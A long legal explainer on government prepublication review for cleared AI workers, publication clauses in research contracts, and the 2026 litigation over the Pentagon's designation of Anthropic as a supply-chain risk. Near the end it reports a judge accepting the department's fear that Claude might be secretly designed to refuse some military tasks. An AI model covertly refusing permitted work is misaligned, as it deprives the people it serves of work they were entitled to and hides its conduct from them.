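Snepp was one intelligence officer with unusual access, but agencies now require a far larger group to submit their writing for review. Critics of that expansion rely on the Supreme Court's *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), a case about outside pay rather than secrets. Congress had banned federal employees from accepting pay for speeches and articles, even on subjects unrelated to their work. Those affected included a postal worker who lectured on the Quaker religion and a government microbiologist who earned almost $3,000 a year from dance reviews and broadcasts.

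The justices found the ban unconstitutional for employees below the most senior grades. When the government disciplines one employee for one statement, a court can look at what the person said and what it disrupted. The ban discouraged speech by a huge number of employees before they had said anything, so the government had a heavier burden. It had to show, with more than speculation about harm, that the speech's effect on the government's actual operation outweighed the interests of all those employees and their potential audiences.

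Prepublication review also restrains many people in advance, so its opponents argue that the government must meet the same burden. An agency would then have to justify the breadth of its rules with evidence, not just point out that some secrets are important. This is a good argument against making an employee submit an essay on an unrelated subject. It's weaker for writing about intelligence work, because most of the speech in the 1995 case had no connection with the speakers' jobs. The justices also cited Snepp's case as an example of a valid limit on job-related speech.

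Five former officials sued the CIA, the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in *Edgar v. Haines*, which the Fourth Circuit decided in 2021. They argued that the agencies' review rules were too broad and vague, and that reviews took too long. One of them, Melvin Goodman, said the CIA had taken 11 months to review a book. Another, Richard Immerman, appealed against deletions from his history of the CIA and eventually published about 80% of the material the agencies had first removed.

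The judges thought the plaintiffs' signed agreements were almost enough to decide the case. They also applied the 1995 test, but *Snepp* had already established that the government has a compelling interest in protecting national security secrets, so they only had to decide whether review was a reasonable and effective way to protect that interest.

They compared the system to a funnel. Authors submit a wide range of material because they might reveal a secret by accident, and the agency then removes only what is classified or otherwise protected. On this view, the broad duty to submit isn't a defect. The comparison works less well when the review leads an author to abandon an article, since no later approval can restore it. The court accepted that such self-censorship was a real enough injury for the plaintiffs to sue, but not that it made the rules unconstitutional.

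The plaintiffs also complained that agencies could delete facts already in the news. The judges replied that a former official who repeats a rumour may confirm it. On delay, they found it enough that the agencies had set themselves target times, and they wouldn't condemn the whole system over a few books that had taken too long. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the 30-day maximum that the same court had set for Marchetti's submissions.

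The plaintiffs made their case harder to win by challenging the rules as a whole, because judges are reluctant to strike down a system that has many lawful uses. The Fourth Circuit expressly didn't decide whether the review of any particular book had taken too long, so an author whose AI policy paper spent a year in review could still challenge that delay.

The plaintiffs in *Edgar v. Haines* asked the Supreme Court to take their case. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press and nine media organisations supported them, arguing that *Snepp*, decided in 1980, doesn't govern today's much larger review system (Reporters Committee, *Edgar v. Haines (formerly Edgar v. Ratcliffe)*). The justices declined on 23 May 2022, which left the lower court's ruling in force but doesn't mean they agreed with it.

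### What authors have had to pay

Snepp had received about $60,000 in advances when the government sued, and the constructive trust also covered his later earnings from the book. More recent authors have lost far more money because their books sold better.

Matt Bissonnette, a former Navy SEAL who took part in the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, described the raid in *No Easy Day* (2012) without submitting the manuscript to the Pentagon. He said his lawyer had told him he didn't need to submit it, but in 2016 he agreed to give the government about $6.8 million in book and speaking income.

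Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about the NSA's surveillance in 2013, published his memoir *Permanent Record* in 2019, also without review. The government sued on the day it came out but didn't try to stop its sale. In 2020 a federal court entered a judgment of more than $5 million against him, covering income from the book and paid speeches.

The suit against John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, ended differently. Bolton had submitted *The Room Where It Happened* for review and spent months making changes. The official reviewing it told him she saw no remaining classified information, but he went ahead with publication before receiving written approval. In June 2020 a judge refused to block the book because copies were already too widely distributed for an order to help, but warned that Bolton might lose his profits. The judge later allowed the government's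 claim to those profits to continue. In June 2021, under a new administration, the Justice Department dropped the suit, and Bolton kept the money, including an advance reported at $2 million.

Having to surrender profits would probably deter AI researchers less than it would deter memoir writers, because a researcher who posts a free paper without the required approval may have no profits. The government could still ask a court to order the researcher to submit future work for review, and a researcher who lost a security clearance could also lose their job.

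### Does the ruling cover a contractor's employees?

An engineer who has always worked for AI companies may hold a clearance to help an intelligence agency run a model on a classified network. If the engineer has personally signed an agreement to submit future writing for review, a court would probably enforce it, even though the Supreme Court's decision concerned someone the CIA employed directly.

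The closest precedent involves Danny Stillman, who worked at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory that the University of California ran under a government contract. Between 1990 and 1999 he made nine trips to China, visited nuclear weapons sites there and wrote a book about the Chinese programme. He submitted it for government review in January 2000, and that October he learned the agencies didn't want any of it published. After he sued, they released most of the manuscript but held back 23 passages.

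In *Stillman v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2003), the D.C. Circuit ruled that Stillman had no First Amendment right to publish the disputed passages if officials had classified them properly, but could publish them if they hadn't. The case then returned to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, where the judge extended the rule for government employees to people with clearances who work with the government under contract (*Stillman v. Central Intelligence Agency*, 2007).

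Stillman argued that he made most of his trips after retiring and learned some of the information as a private citizen. The judge answered that he couldn't have obtained it without his clearances and secrecy agreements. If an AI engineer changes jobs and a contact from a classified project later explains how an agency tests its models, the engineer may also have trouble showing that they learned it as a private citizen.

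The ruling in Stillman's case strongly supports stopping a contractor's employee from publishing secrets. It gives weaker support for taking the profits of an employee who publishes harmless material without review, because Stillman had submitted his book and didn't dispute his duty to do so. Snowden's case is closer to that situation, since he had worked at the NSA through private contractors and the government relied partly on agreements he had signed there. But the government also relied on his agreements with the CIA, which had employed him directly. The Pentagon's rules cover contractors too, but the judges in *Edgar v. Haines* had no reason to consider contractors' staff separately, because all five plaintiffs had worked for the government.

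Even before *Snepp*, working for a private company was no defence against enforcement of a government secrecy agreement. In *Marchetti*, the Fourth Circuit relied on a 1918 case in which the government had enforced such an agreement against a manufacturer that wanted to reveal a torpedo's details to other customers.

The argument for review weakens as the worker's access to secrets decreases. The majority in Snepp wrote that few government jobs involved more trust than his. In the early 1980s the Department of Justice examined the review rules of the International Communications Agency, which handled American information programmes abroad, and concluded that courts would refuse to enforce them in many situations, notably against people who lacked regular access to classified information and were expressing personal opinions. An engineer who repairs a chatbot for a civilian agency and never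 sees a secret would have a similar argument against review. So might someone who works with an agency that, unlike the CIA director, has no legal duty to protect intelligence sources.

An engineer who never signed a personal agreement is in an even stronger position. The company's contract may require it to control what its staff publish, and the company could dismiss someone who ignores its rules. But the Supreme Court's remark about restrictions without an express agreement referred to a government agency's employees. In McGehee's case, the D.C. Circuit noted that the justices hadn't decided whether the government could take an author's profits without a signed promise.

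## Which AI workers must submit their writing for government review, and how does review work?

Whether an AI worker must submit their writing for government review depends mainly on which agreements they signed to get access to classified information. People sign Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement, before they see any classified information. They also sign Form 4414 before they see sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is classified intelligence that requires separate permission. Of the two, only Form 4414 contains a general duty to submit writing for review.

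ODNI's *Standard Form 312* (2013) forbids signers to give classified information to anyone who isn't authorized to have it. Signers who are unsure whether something is classified must confirm with an official that it isn't before disclosing it. A researcher who has no doubt can publish without asking, but is responsible for any mistake.

Form 4414 covers any writing, including fiction, that contains or purports to contain sensitive compartmented information (SCI) or describes activities that produce or relate to it. It also covers writing that the signer has reason to believe is derived from SCI. The signer must submit the draft and receive written permission before showing it to anyone without SCI access. The agency has 30 working days to respond.

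| | Standard Form 312 | Form 4414 |
|---|---|---|
| When the signer must ask | When unsure whether information is classified | Whenever a draft contains, describes or may derive from SCI |
| Who answers | An authorized official | The agency that last authorized the signer's SCI access |
| How long the duty lasts | For life, unless the government releases the signer in writing | The same |
| Income the signer gives up | Income from improperly disclosing classified information | Income from any publication that breaks the agreement |

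An author who signed Form 4414 could lose the income from a book that contained no secrets, as Frank Snepp did under his CIA agreement.

Neither duty ends when the signer changes employer. An engineer who gets SCI access at one AI company and then joins a rival still owes the duty. The rival can't waive it, because the engineer made the promise to the government. The engineer also can't show a covered draft to the new company's editors or lawyers before government review, unless they have SCI access too.

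### What the intelligence agencies expect

In July 2024 the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 711, the first review rules to cover all the intelligence agencies. It applies to anyone, including contractors, whom one of those agencies sponsored for access to classified intelligence. That group is wider than the people with SCI access, so an agency may tell someone who signed only Standard Form 312 to submit their writing. It's unclear how far that instruction would bind someone who never agreed to it, because the directive leaves existing agreements unchanged. People with older agreements can ask to replace them with new ones that match the directive.

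The directive covers "non-official" material, meaning anything a person doesn't write for the government. This can include a paper that a researcher writes for an AI company, even as part of their job.

Authors must submit material if a "fully-informed person" might reasonably think it contains or derives from classified intelligence. Some readers thought this required them to submit everything, since nobody can know what a fully informed person would conclude. ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711*, a memo with a 2025 reference number, narrowed the test. Authors who believe a text is unclassified should still submit it if they think an informed intelligence professional might reasonably disagree. They needn't submit it if they have a factual basis for thinking no such professional would reasonably disagree, such as an official statement that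 already discloses everything they want to mention.

Former intelligence agency employees send their drafts to the agency that last employed them. People in industry send theirs to the agency that sponsored their clearance. If they don't know which agency that was, they can ask their company's security office or the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency.

### Submitting a text to the Pentagon

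The Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review (DOPSR) reviews both defence companies' work products and private writing by people who hold or once held clearances, according to the Department of War's *Publication Security Review* (2021). The rules for company papers differ from those for private writing, such as an engineer's own book.

Under the Department of Defense's *Directive-type Memorandum 24-005* (2024), current and former personnel must submit private writing for review if a nondisclosure agreement requires it, or if the text contains official department information and relates to national security. Official information includes anything that "relates to information in the custody and control of the DoD", which could cover much of the writing about military AI. Personnel include people whom the department hires through a contractual arrangement. The department's answers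 to common questions also list contractors who have had access to its information or facilities, and include research papers among the material to submit. Books on gardening or cooking don't need review if they have no connection with the author's defence work.

Former personnel can send their work to DOPSR or to the part of the department where they last worked. Most current personnel submit through their own part of the department, such as the Army, and only staff in the Secretary's office submit directly to DOPSR. Authors must submit the full, final text themselves, so an AI company's lawyers can't do it for them. An author who wants to release an abstract early must have it cleared separately, and that clearance doesn't cover the paper.

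Authors must submit speeches at least 5 business days ahead, articles and blog posts 15 days, technical papers 20 days and books 120 days. The office treats these periods as targets, and an author who hasn't heard back by then still can't publish. If a review will take more than 120 business days, a colonel or an official of similar rank must explain the delay. Reviews longer than 180 business days need approval from a general or senior executive, and those longer than 240, or about 11 months, must be justified in writing to the department's director of administration.

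DOPSR can clear a text as it stands, require or recommend changes, or both, or refuse clearance. The department promises not to take administrative or legal action against authors who submit in good faith and make every change, including the recommended ones, even if someone later finds a secret in the cleared text. Authors may ignore a recommendation, but they then lose this protection.

Reviewers can require authors to remove classified information, anything protected by statute or regulation, and any information whose release the department could show to be an "identifiable and describable risk to national security". The Fourth Circuit allowed the CIA to block only classified information in Victor Marchetti's case, so an author might well challenge a cut based on the last ground.

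An author has 30 days to ask DOPSR to reconsider and 60 days to appeal to a senior defence intelligence official, and must finish the appeal before going to court. The appeal is badly designed for researchers because authors have to provide evidence that the government has officially acknowledged, released or declassified the disputed information, and a list of press articles isn't enough. If DOPSR deletes a result that an AI researcher found independently on a home computer, the researcher has no official release to cite, because the government never had the result. Directive 711 is more sensible on this point because it lets authors appeal with any material that supports their claim that the information isn't classified.

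### The CIA's broader rules

The CIA's board reviews writing by current and former officers and contractors who signed the agency's standard secrecy agreement. They must submit anything related to intelligence, and anything on a topic if they had access to classified information about it at the agency, even if they never worked on it. The CIA's *Prepublication Classification Review Board* lists scientific or technological developments "discussed in an intelligence context" among the subjects that require review. A former CIA data scientist could probably publish a general paper on training language models without review, but not an article on how spies might use them.

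The CIA also defines publication broadly, to include speeches, résumés, tattoos and even showing a draft to a family member. Résumés can't contain technical details of agency work, which is a difficulty for engineers applying to AI companies. The CIA asks people to submit no more than two résumés a year. The Defense Intelligence Agency is less strict and only recommends review to former employees who want to post a résumé on a public website (DIA's *PrePublication Review*).

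Under Directive 711, agencies should aim to review ordinary submissions within 30 business days and long ones within 90 days. The CIA warns authors that reviewing even a résumé may take several weeks to months.

### Delays and attempts at reform

Good recent figures on the volume of writing under review are hard to find. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, reported in 2019 that the government had received fewer than 100 manuscripts a year in the early days of review and now averaged more than 3,000. In a 2015 overview, the CIA calculated that its average reviewer dealt with more than 736 pages a day. That is about 40 seconds per page in an eight-hour day.

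More recently, DOPSR has warned on its website that book-length reviews take several months because submissions have increased, though it doesn't say by how much. Some take much longer. According to The Black Vault's *New Documents Detail Slow Multi-Agency Vetting of Skinwalkers at the Pentagon*, a book on a government UFO programme was submitted in March 2020 and the office took more than a year to review it, although the three agencies named in the records all cleared it.

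Directive 711 should have produced better statistics, because each agency has to record its submissions, response dates and appeals and send the figures to ODNI every year. ODNI's reports on how the directive was working were due in July 2025 and July 2026, but the directive doesn't require anyone to publish them, and no public version seems to have appeared.

Reformers were disappointed in the directive from the start. Just Security's *The ODNI's New and Disappointing Prepublication Review Process* credited it with some procedural improvements but called it a missed opportunity. The directive sets no firm deadline and gives authors no rights they could enforce in court. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reported that many people, including one of its own authors, had turned down national security jobs because of the lifetime review duty. AI researchers may be especially likely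 to refuse such jobs, since they usually expect to publish throughout their careers.

The Pentagon's temporary memo was due to expire in November 2025, but the department revised it that September and extended it to 8 November 2026, according to the Department of War's *Directive-Type Memorandums*, a list with entries up to May 2026. The extended expiry date has now passed, so authors should check whether the department has extended the memo again or replaced it before they rely on its deadlines. Another extension would be unsurprising, because the same list shows that the department has changed a temporary memo from 2017 nine times. If the memo has lapsed, the department's older review instructions probably apply again. Signed agreements remain in force either way.

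Complaints about individual decisions continue. Fondacaro (2026), in *CIA Issues Contradictory Letters Shooting Down CNN Defamation Tell-All Book*, reported that the CIA had turned down a Navy veteran's book in contradictory letters. The report comes from NewsBusters, a conservative site that campaigns against CNN and similar outlets, and covers a single book, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

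### Which AI workers this affects

AI companies don't publish lists of staff who have signed secrecy agreements, but public records show that several groups are probably covered.

Some staff at AI companies hold clearances. OpenAI said in early 2026 that cleared employees would be involved when the Pentagon used its models on classified networks, and Anthropic had already worked with nuclear weapons officials on tests in a top secret environment. Cleared employees must have signed Standard Form 312 or an equivalent before they saw anything classified. They would also have signed Form 4414 if they received SCI, but neither company has disclosed whether they did. A top secret clearance doesn't by itself give access to SCI.

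Former officials are easier to identify. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board a few months later. Tarun Chhabra worked on technology policy at the White House's National Security Council before leading Anthropic's national security policy team. Their signed agreements aren't public, but running the NSA requires access to SCI, so Nakasone almost certainly has a lifelong review duty. Chhabra very probably does too, since Directive 711 expressly includes White House staff whose access an intelligence agency sponsored. Both would need to consider submitting an article about AI and foreign spying for review before publishing it, but probably not one about OpenAI's or Anthropic's consumer products.

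Government evaluators face different review rules for their private writing. NSA staff who measure models' hacking abilities must follow both intelligence-agency and Pentagon rules, because the NSA is an intelligence agency within the Pentagon. The Commerce Department's testing centre is part of neither the Pentagon nor the intelligence community. Its agreements with developers support classified testing, so some of its evaluators presumably hold clearances, but those who test only public models may have signed nothing that requires review. All these evaluators need their agency's approval for papers they write as part of their government jobs.

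In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201, to advise it on technology. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. The Army hasn't said which secrecy agreements they signed.

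Reservists such as Bosworth probably have a review duty even if they never signed Form 4414, because the Pentagon's 2024 memo covers reservists who perform official duties, including part-time training. If Bosworth wrote an article about headsets for soldiers that used something he had learned as an officer, he would have to submit it to the Army. He wouldn't need to submit an article about Meta's consumer glasses that drew only on his work at Meta. It could be hard to separate what he learned in each job, since Meta also helps develop military headsets and he might hear about the same problem in both.

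### Reporting wrongdoing

Neither form stops a signer from reporting wrongdoing through channels Congress created. Standard Form 312 states that it doesn't change a signer's rights to communicate with Congress, report to an inspector general or use other whistleblower protections. The government added much of this wording in 2013, according to FAS's *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*.

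Suppose an AI engineer with a security clearance discovers that officials hid a classified test in which a model gave soldiers dangerous advice. The engineer can report it to the Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog with staff cleared to receive such information. Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can also take an "urgent concern" to Congress's intelligence committees, normally after notifying an inspector general and getting instructions for doing so securely. Congress has prohibited reprisals against people who use these channels properly, including employees of intelligence contractors.

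The engineer can't post the same facts online, because these laws permit disclosure only to particular recipients. The main whistleblower law for civil servants protects some disclosures to the press and public, but not of information that an executive order requires to be kept secret in the interest of national defence or foreign affairs, which includes classified information. The exclusion applies however serious the wrongdoing is, and telling Congress about classified information doesn't declassify it.

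Federal whistleblower law can protect some disclosures of unclassified information. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to cut security on flights. The law excludes disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", but the Court held that this meant prohibited by statute, and only a regulation had prohibited MacLean's disclosure. A civil servant who tests AI models might therefore have some protection for revealing controlled unclassified information (CUI) that shows a serious danger, if no statute forbids the disclosure. An AI company's employee can't rely on the ruling, because the law in MacLean's case covers federal employees.

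The Pentagon's memo also requires current and former personnel to submit for review any congressional testimony they prepare in a private capacity, if it falls within the mandatory categories. A former defence official may therefore need DOPSR's clearance to read a statement on military AI at an open hearing, but could report a classified abuse to an inspector general without it.

### Posting about a model evaluation

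Suppose the NSA gave a researcher at an AI company access to SCI so they could help test models on a classified network. The researcher signed both forms. A year later, the researcher has joined another company and wants to write a blog post about how well its newest model does on a public hacking benchmark.

The scores come from public questions and the new company's own computers, so the researcher can probably publish them without government review. But the researcher also argues in the draft that the benchmark understates the danger, because real attackers combine their tools in a way the questions don't test. The researcher first learned this from an intelligence report. A security firm has since described the same method on its website, but the government has never confirmed it. An informed intelligence professional might reasonably think the passage is still classified, so the researcher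 has to submit it.

The researcher should send the draft to the NSA, which sponsored the access, before any colleague without the right clearance reads it. The researcher should allow at least six weeks, since the agency aims to finish in 30 business days and may need to consult others. If the new model launches in three weeks, the researcher could publish a separate post with only the scores in time for the launch. That post must not hint at what the first draft said, for example by saying that the benchmark misses something the researcher isn't allowed to discuss.

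The NSA might approve the argument if the researcher describes the weakness in more general terms, and Directive 711 encourages reviewers to help find such wording. If the NSA refuses, the researcher has 60 business days to appeal. The security firm's article may help, but an official statement that describes the same method would be much stronger evidence.

If the researcher had signed only Standard Form 312 and received no separate instruction to submit their writing, they could publish the scores in the same way. They would still need an official to confirm that the passage about attackers was unclassified, because they learned the information from a classified report and couldn't be sure that its appearance on a website had declassified it.

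## When can a court strike down a publication condition?

A court can refuse to enforce a publication condition if the government is using its money to control speech that it couldn't restrict directly. In the leading research example, the National Heart, Lung and Blood Institute, a federal health agency, offered Stanford University a $1.5 million contract to help test a new implanted device that assists a failing heart. Two centres would each give the device to 10 patients, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

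The contract's "confidentiality of information" clause would have required Stanford's researchers to get the agency's approval before releasing "preliminary unvalidated findings" that could harm the public or the agency itself. The agency had some reason to worry about the public, since patients might make bad decisions based on early results from a few implants. But the clause would also have let officials hold back a finding because it embarrassed them.

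Stanford considered this censorship and refused to sign. The agency withdrew its offer and chose another institution, and Stanford sued on 24 October 1990, according to the Stanford University News Service. Eleven months later, in *Board of Trustees of Leland Stanford Junior University v. Sullivan* (1991), Judge Harold Greene of the federal district court in Washington ruled the clause unconstitutional.

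### Why Stanford won

Greene had to address a Supreme Court decision from four months earlier that seemed to favour the government. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the justices had allowed the government to stop federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion. They reasoned that the government had chosen to fund one activity and not another, and could keep its money from supporting speech outside the programme's scope. A clinic could still use other money for abortion counselling if it kept that work separate, and its doctors could say what they liked outside the project.

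Greene found that the Stanford clause restricted much more speech than the rule in *Rust*. A doctor in a family planning project could discuss abortion after work, but Oyer couldn't have discussed his unapproved findings anywhere, even in his own time. Greene also found the clause too vague, because a researcher would have trouble predicting which findings officials might consider "preliminary" or harmful to the agency, and might keep quiet to be safe. The justices in *Rust* had warned that vague or overly broad funding conditions are a particular problem at universities, which depend on free expression.

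The government's argument was stronger than this result suggests. The findings would have existed only because the government paid for the trial, so a limit on releasing them arguably stayed within the programme. But paying for an experiment is different from paying for a message. In *Rust*, the government was paying doctors to give certain advice, so it could decide what the advice covered. It was paying Oyer to test a device, and his paper would have been his own account of the results. The Supreme Court later gave this distinction some support in *Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001), where it described *Rust* as a case about private speakers delivering the government's information.

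Greene's decision has limited weight because a district court's ruling doesn't bind other judges, even in the same courthouse. No appeals court appears to have adopted or rejected his reasoning about publication clauses, and the Supreme Court didn't rely on it in its main later decision on funding conditions. The ruling may have been more useful in negotiations, such as the one over a similar State Department clause.

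### The test for funding conditions

The later decision concerned billions of dollars that Congress had provided to fight HIV/AIDS abroad. Congress prohibited organisations from spending the money to promote prostitution or its legalisation. It also required most organisations receiving the money to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some American groups wanted to stay neutral, because taking a public position could make it harder to work in some countries.

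In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to two to strike down a requirement that groups receiving federal HIV/AIDS funding adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Unlike the rule on how the groups spent federal money, which wasn't in dispute, this requirement controlled what they said as organisations, including when they were spending their own money.

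The government may therefore use a condition to define the programme it pays for, but not to control speech outside that programme. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2013) noted that if an organisation dislikes a limit on how it spends a grant, it can usually only turn down the money. A court is more likely to intervene if the condition would make the organisation change what it says outside the funded programme.

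The line isn't always clear. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, acknowledged that the government can define almost any programme broadly enough to include the condition it wants. For example, an agency could describe a grant as support for "a laboratory that publishes responsibly", then argue that its approval of all the laboratory's papers is part of the programme. If courts accepted that description, the test would give grant recipients very little protection.

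In dissent, Justice Scalia argued that the government may choose partners who share its goals. An AI agency might similarly want to fund only laboratories that are careful with dangerous findings. That is reasonable, but the agency could choose them by examining applicants' records, without needing a veto over papers it didn't fund.

An AI company's foreign subsidiaries may not have this protection. When the HIV/AIDS dispute returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020), the Court ruled that the American groups' legally separate foreign affiliates had no First Amendment rights. A company with a separately incorporated laboratory in London might therefore be able to challenge a condition on its American researchers' speech but not the same condition on the London laboratory's speech.

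### Three clauses an AI company might face

**Review of the contract's own results.** Suppose the Army pays a company to measure how well a model identifies vehicles in aerial photographs, and requires approval before the company publishes the results. A court would probably enforce the approval requirement. The Army paid for the measurements, it has an obvious interest in hiding its systems' weaknesses from enemies, and the company can still publish its other research.

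Greene's ruling is the main argument against enforcement, since Stanford's clause also covered results the government had paid for. The Pentagon's disclosure clause lists no grounds for refusal, so the contracting officer has even less guidance than the heart agency had. A judge who agreed with Greene might find that worrying, especially if the contractor were a university. The company would have its best case if the officer approved flattering results and blocked unflattering ones that posed no security risk.

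**Review of information about "any program related to" the contract.** This part of the Pentagon's clause is easier to defend if it covers only what the company learns through its work. Suppose engineers on the photograph project attend a meeting about a drone program that will use their model. The government has a good reason to control what they reveal about that program, even though a different contract pays for the drone.

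The wording could also cover research the Army didn't fund. Suppose a policy researcher at the same company, who has never worked with the Army, interviews outside engineers and writes a critical report on the drone. The report pertains to a related programme, and the interviews may contain facts that aren't yet public. But the Army didn't pay for the report or supply its information, so requiring approval would restrict speech outside the funded work. A judge might avoid the constitutional question by interpreting "related" narrowly. The company would probably do better to challenge the clause's use against this report than to challenge the whole clause.

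A publication condition would be hardest to defend if it covered all of a laboratory's research, including privately funded work. For example, an agency might give a laboratory $2 million to study one kind of cyberattack, then demand to approve every safety paper from the laboratory's $200 million private research budget. The Supreme Court struck down a similarly broad condition in *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984). Congress had barred public broadcasters that took federal grants from airing editorials, even if nearly all their money came from elsewhere. The justices objected that a station couldn't use its private money to editorialise separately.

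The agency's best response would be that the laboratory can't keep its government and private work apart. If the same engineers use the same model for both, a privately funded paper could reveal what they learned from the agency. The court in *Rust* let the government require separate facilities and accounts, so an agency could probably insist on separate teams and computer systems. It could also protect information it had supplied, wherever that information ended up. Neither power would justify reviewing a paper by researchers who had no contact with the government project.

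### Why security clearances are different

A security clearance can restrict what someone writes for life, even in their own time and without government money. The same restriction would probably fail the test from the 2013 case if it were attached to an ordinary research grant. Courts enforce it against people with clearances because the government gives them access to classified information.

A grant recipient receives money and produces its own findings, whereas a person with a clearance receives the government's secrets. The government can forbid people it trusts with those secrets to reveal them, so by promising secrecy they don't give up a right to publish that they would otherwise have. This explains the limit on publishing classified information, but the duty to submit even a harmless manuscript for review rests on the reasoning in *Snepp* about trust and accidental disclosure.

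That reasoning doesn't apply to staff who have never seen a secret, such as those running a public benchmark for a civilian agency. An agency that wanted to review their later writing would have to defend that review requirement as a funding condition.

Suppose five engineers at a company have clearances for a military project and the company's 500 other employees don't. The five engineers' access to secrets doesn't give the government a reason to review what the other 500 write.

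### When does a signature waive the right to publish?

The government could answer most of these challenges by pointing out that the company agreed to the clause. But everyone who accepts government money agrees to its terms, so if agreement always settled the matter, the limits on funding conditions would protect almost no one. A judge may therefore have to decide both whether the condition is lawful and whether the signer validly gave up the right to object.

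Courts don't readily assume that someone has waived a constitutional right. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), a case about union fees, the Supreme Court required a waiver to be freely given and shown by "clear and compelling" evidence. A large AI company whose lawyers spent months negotiating a publication clause would struggle to claim it hadn't understood it. A start-up might have a better argument if its subcontract listed the clause only by number, but courts generally expect businesses to know what they sign.

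A court can refuse to enforce even a voluntary promise if keeping it would do too much harm to the public. In *Overbey v. Mayor of Baltimore* (2019), a woman settled a police misconduct claim against the city for $63,000 and promised not to discuss it. After she responded to online comments about the case, the city kept half the money. The Fourth Circuit refused to enforce her promise because the public's interest in hearing about police misconduct outweighed the city's reasons for wanting her silence.

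Two years later, the same court relied heavily on signed agreements when it upheld prepublication review in *Edgar v. Haines*. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if the government's reason for wanting silence matters, since Baltimore was mostly protecting itself from criticism and the intelligence agencies were protecting secrets. An agency that used a publication clause to hide a benefits chatbot's mistakes would look more like Baltimore, while one that used it to hide a flaw in a missile defence system would look more like the intelligence agencies.

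Stanford refused to sign, so the government couldn't argue that it had waived any rights. But it lost the award and waited almost a year for a judgment. A small company that needs the money may be unable to refuse. If it signs, it can still ask a court to rule on the clause before it publishes, which is safer than breaking the clause and then arguing in its defence that the clause is unconstitutional.

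### Can the government punish a contractor for speaking publicly?

An AI company may keep quiet for fear of losing government business even if no publication clause binds it. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a case brought by a Kansas rubbish hauler who had criticised the county board, the Supreme Court ruled that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from losing existing contracts because of their speech. Courts weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interests as a customer. The Supreme Court did not decide whether companies bidding for new contracts have the same protection.

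In 2026 two courts considered a much larger dispute and disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Department of War use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended the refusal on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence work. The department relied on two statutes for the designation, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

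Anthropic won the California case on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. Some of the best evidence of motive came from the department's own memo justifying the designation, in which an official cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

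The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had stayed silent. Its lawyers argued that the department objected to the company's contract terms, not its public statements, and would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. They also emphasised how hard AI models are to inspect. WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that they called the models "staggeringly enormous and opaque" at a July hearing.

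Lin wasn't persuaded, because the department had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years, had given the company a top secret facility clearance during that time, and first raised the possibility of a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public. Lin also rejected the argument that the Constitution doesn't protect speech connected with contract negotiations. Lin reasoned that Anthropic was discussing how the government should use advanced AI, which is a matter of public concern.

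The government wanted Lin to apply the more lenient test for contractors from *Umbehr*. She decided that it didn't fit because the government had done much more than a dissatisfied customer could. Hegseth had told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. She also found that Anthropic would win even under the lenient test. She borrowed a standard from *Edgar v. Haines* and concluded that no reasonable person could call the measures against Anthropic a "reasonable and effective" way to protect national security.

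Lin's judgment left the department free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic and to end its contracts lawfully. A contractor can therefore win a retaliation case and still lose the government as a customer.

In the latest ruling on the dispute, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result and upheld the department's designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected and that the designation had harmed the company, but he saw no causal link between the advocacy and the designation, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons.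 The department acted only after Anthropic refused a contract term allowing "all lawful uses".

Katsas also accepted that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would secretly design Claude to refuse some military tasks, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute didn't authorise the designation, so she didn't address retaliation.

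Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the department wasn't punishing Anthropic for its general views on AI safety. It's weaker evidence that the statement of 26 February played no part, because Amodei used that statement both to refuse the term and to criticise the department's demand. The memo's complaint about the press suggests that the publicity mattered too. The two courts also placed the burden of proof differently. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted without the speech, while Katsas found that Anthropic hadn't shown that the speech caused the designation.

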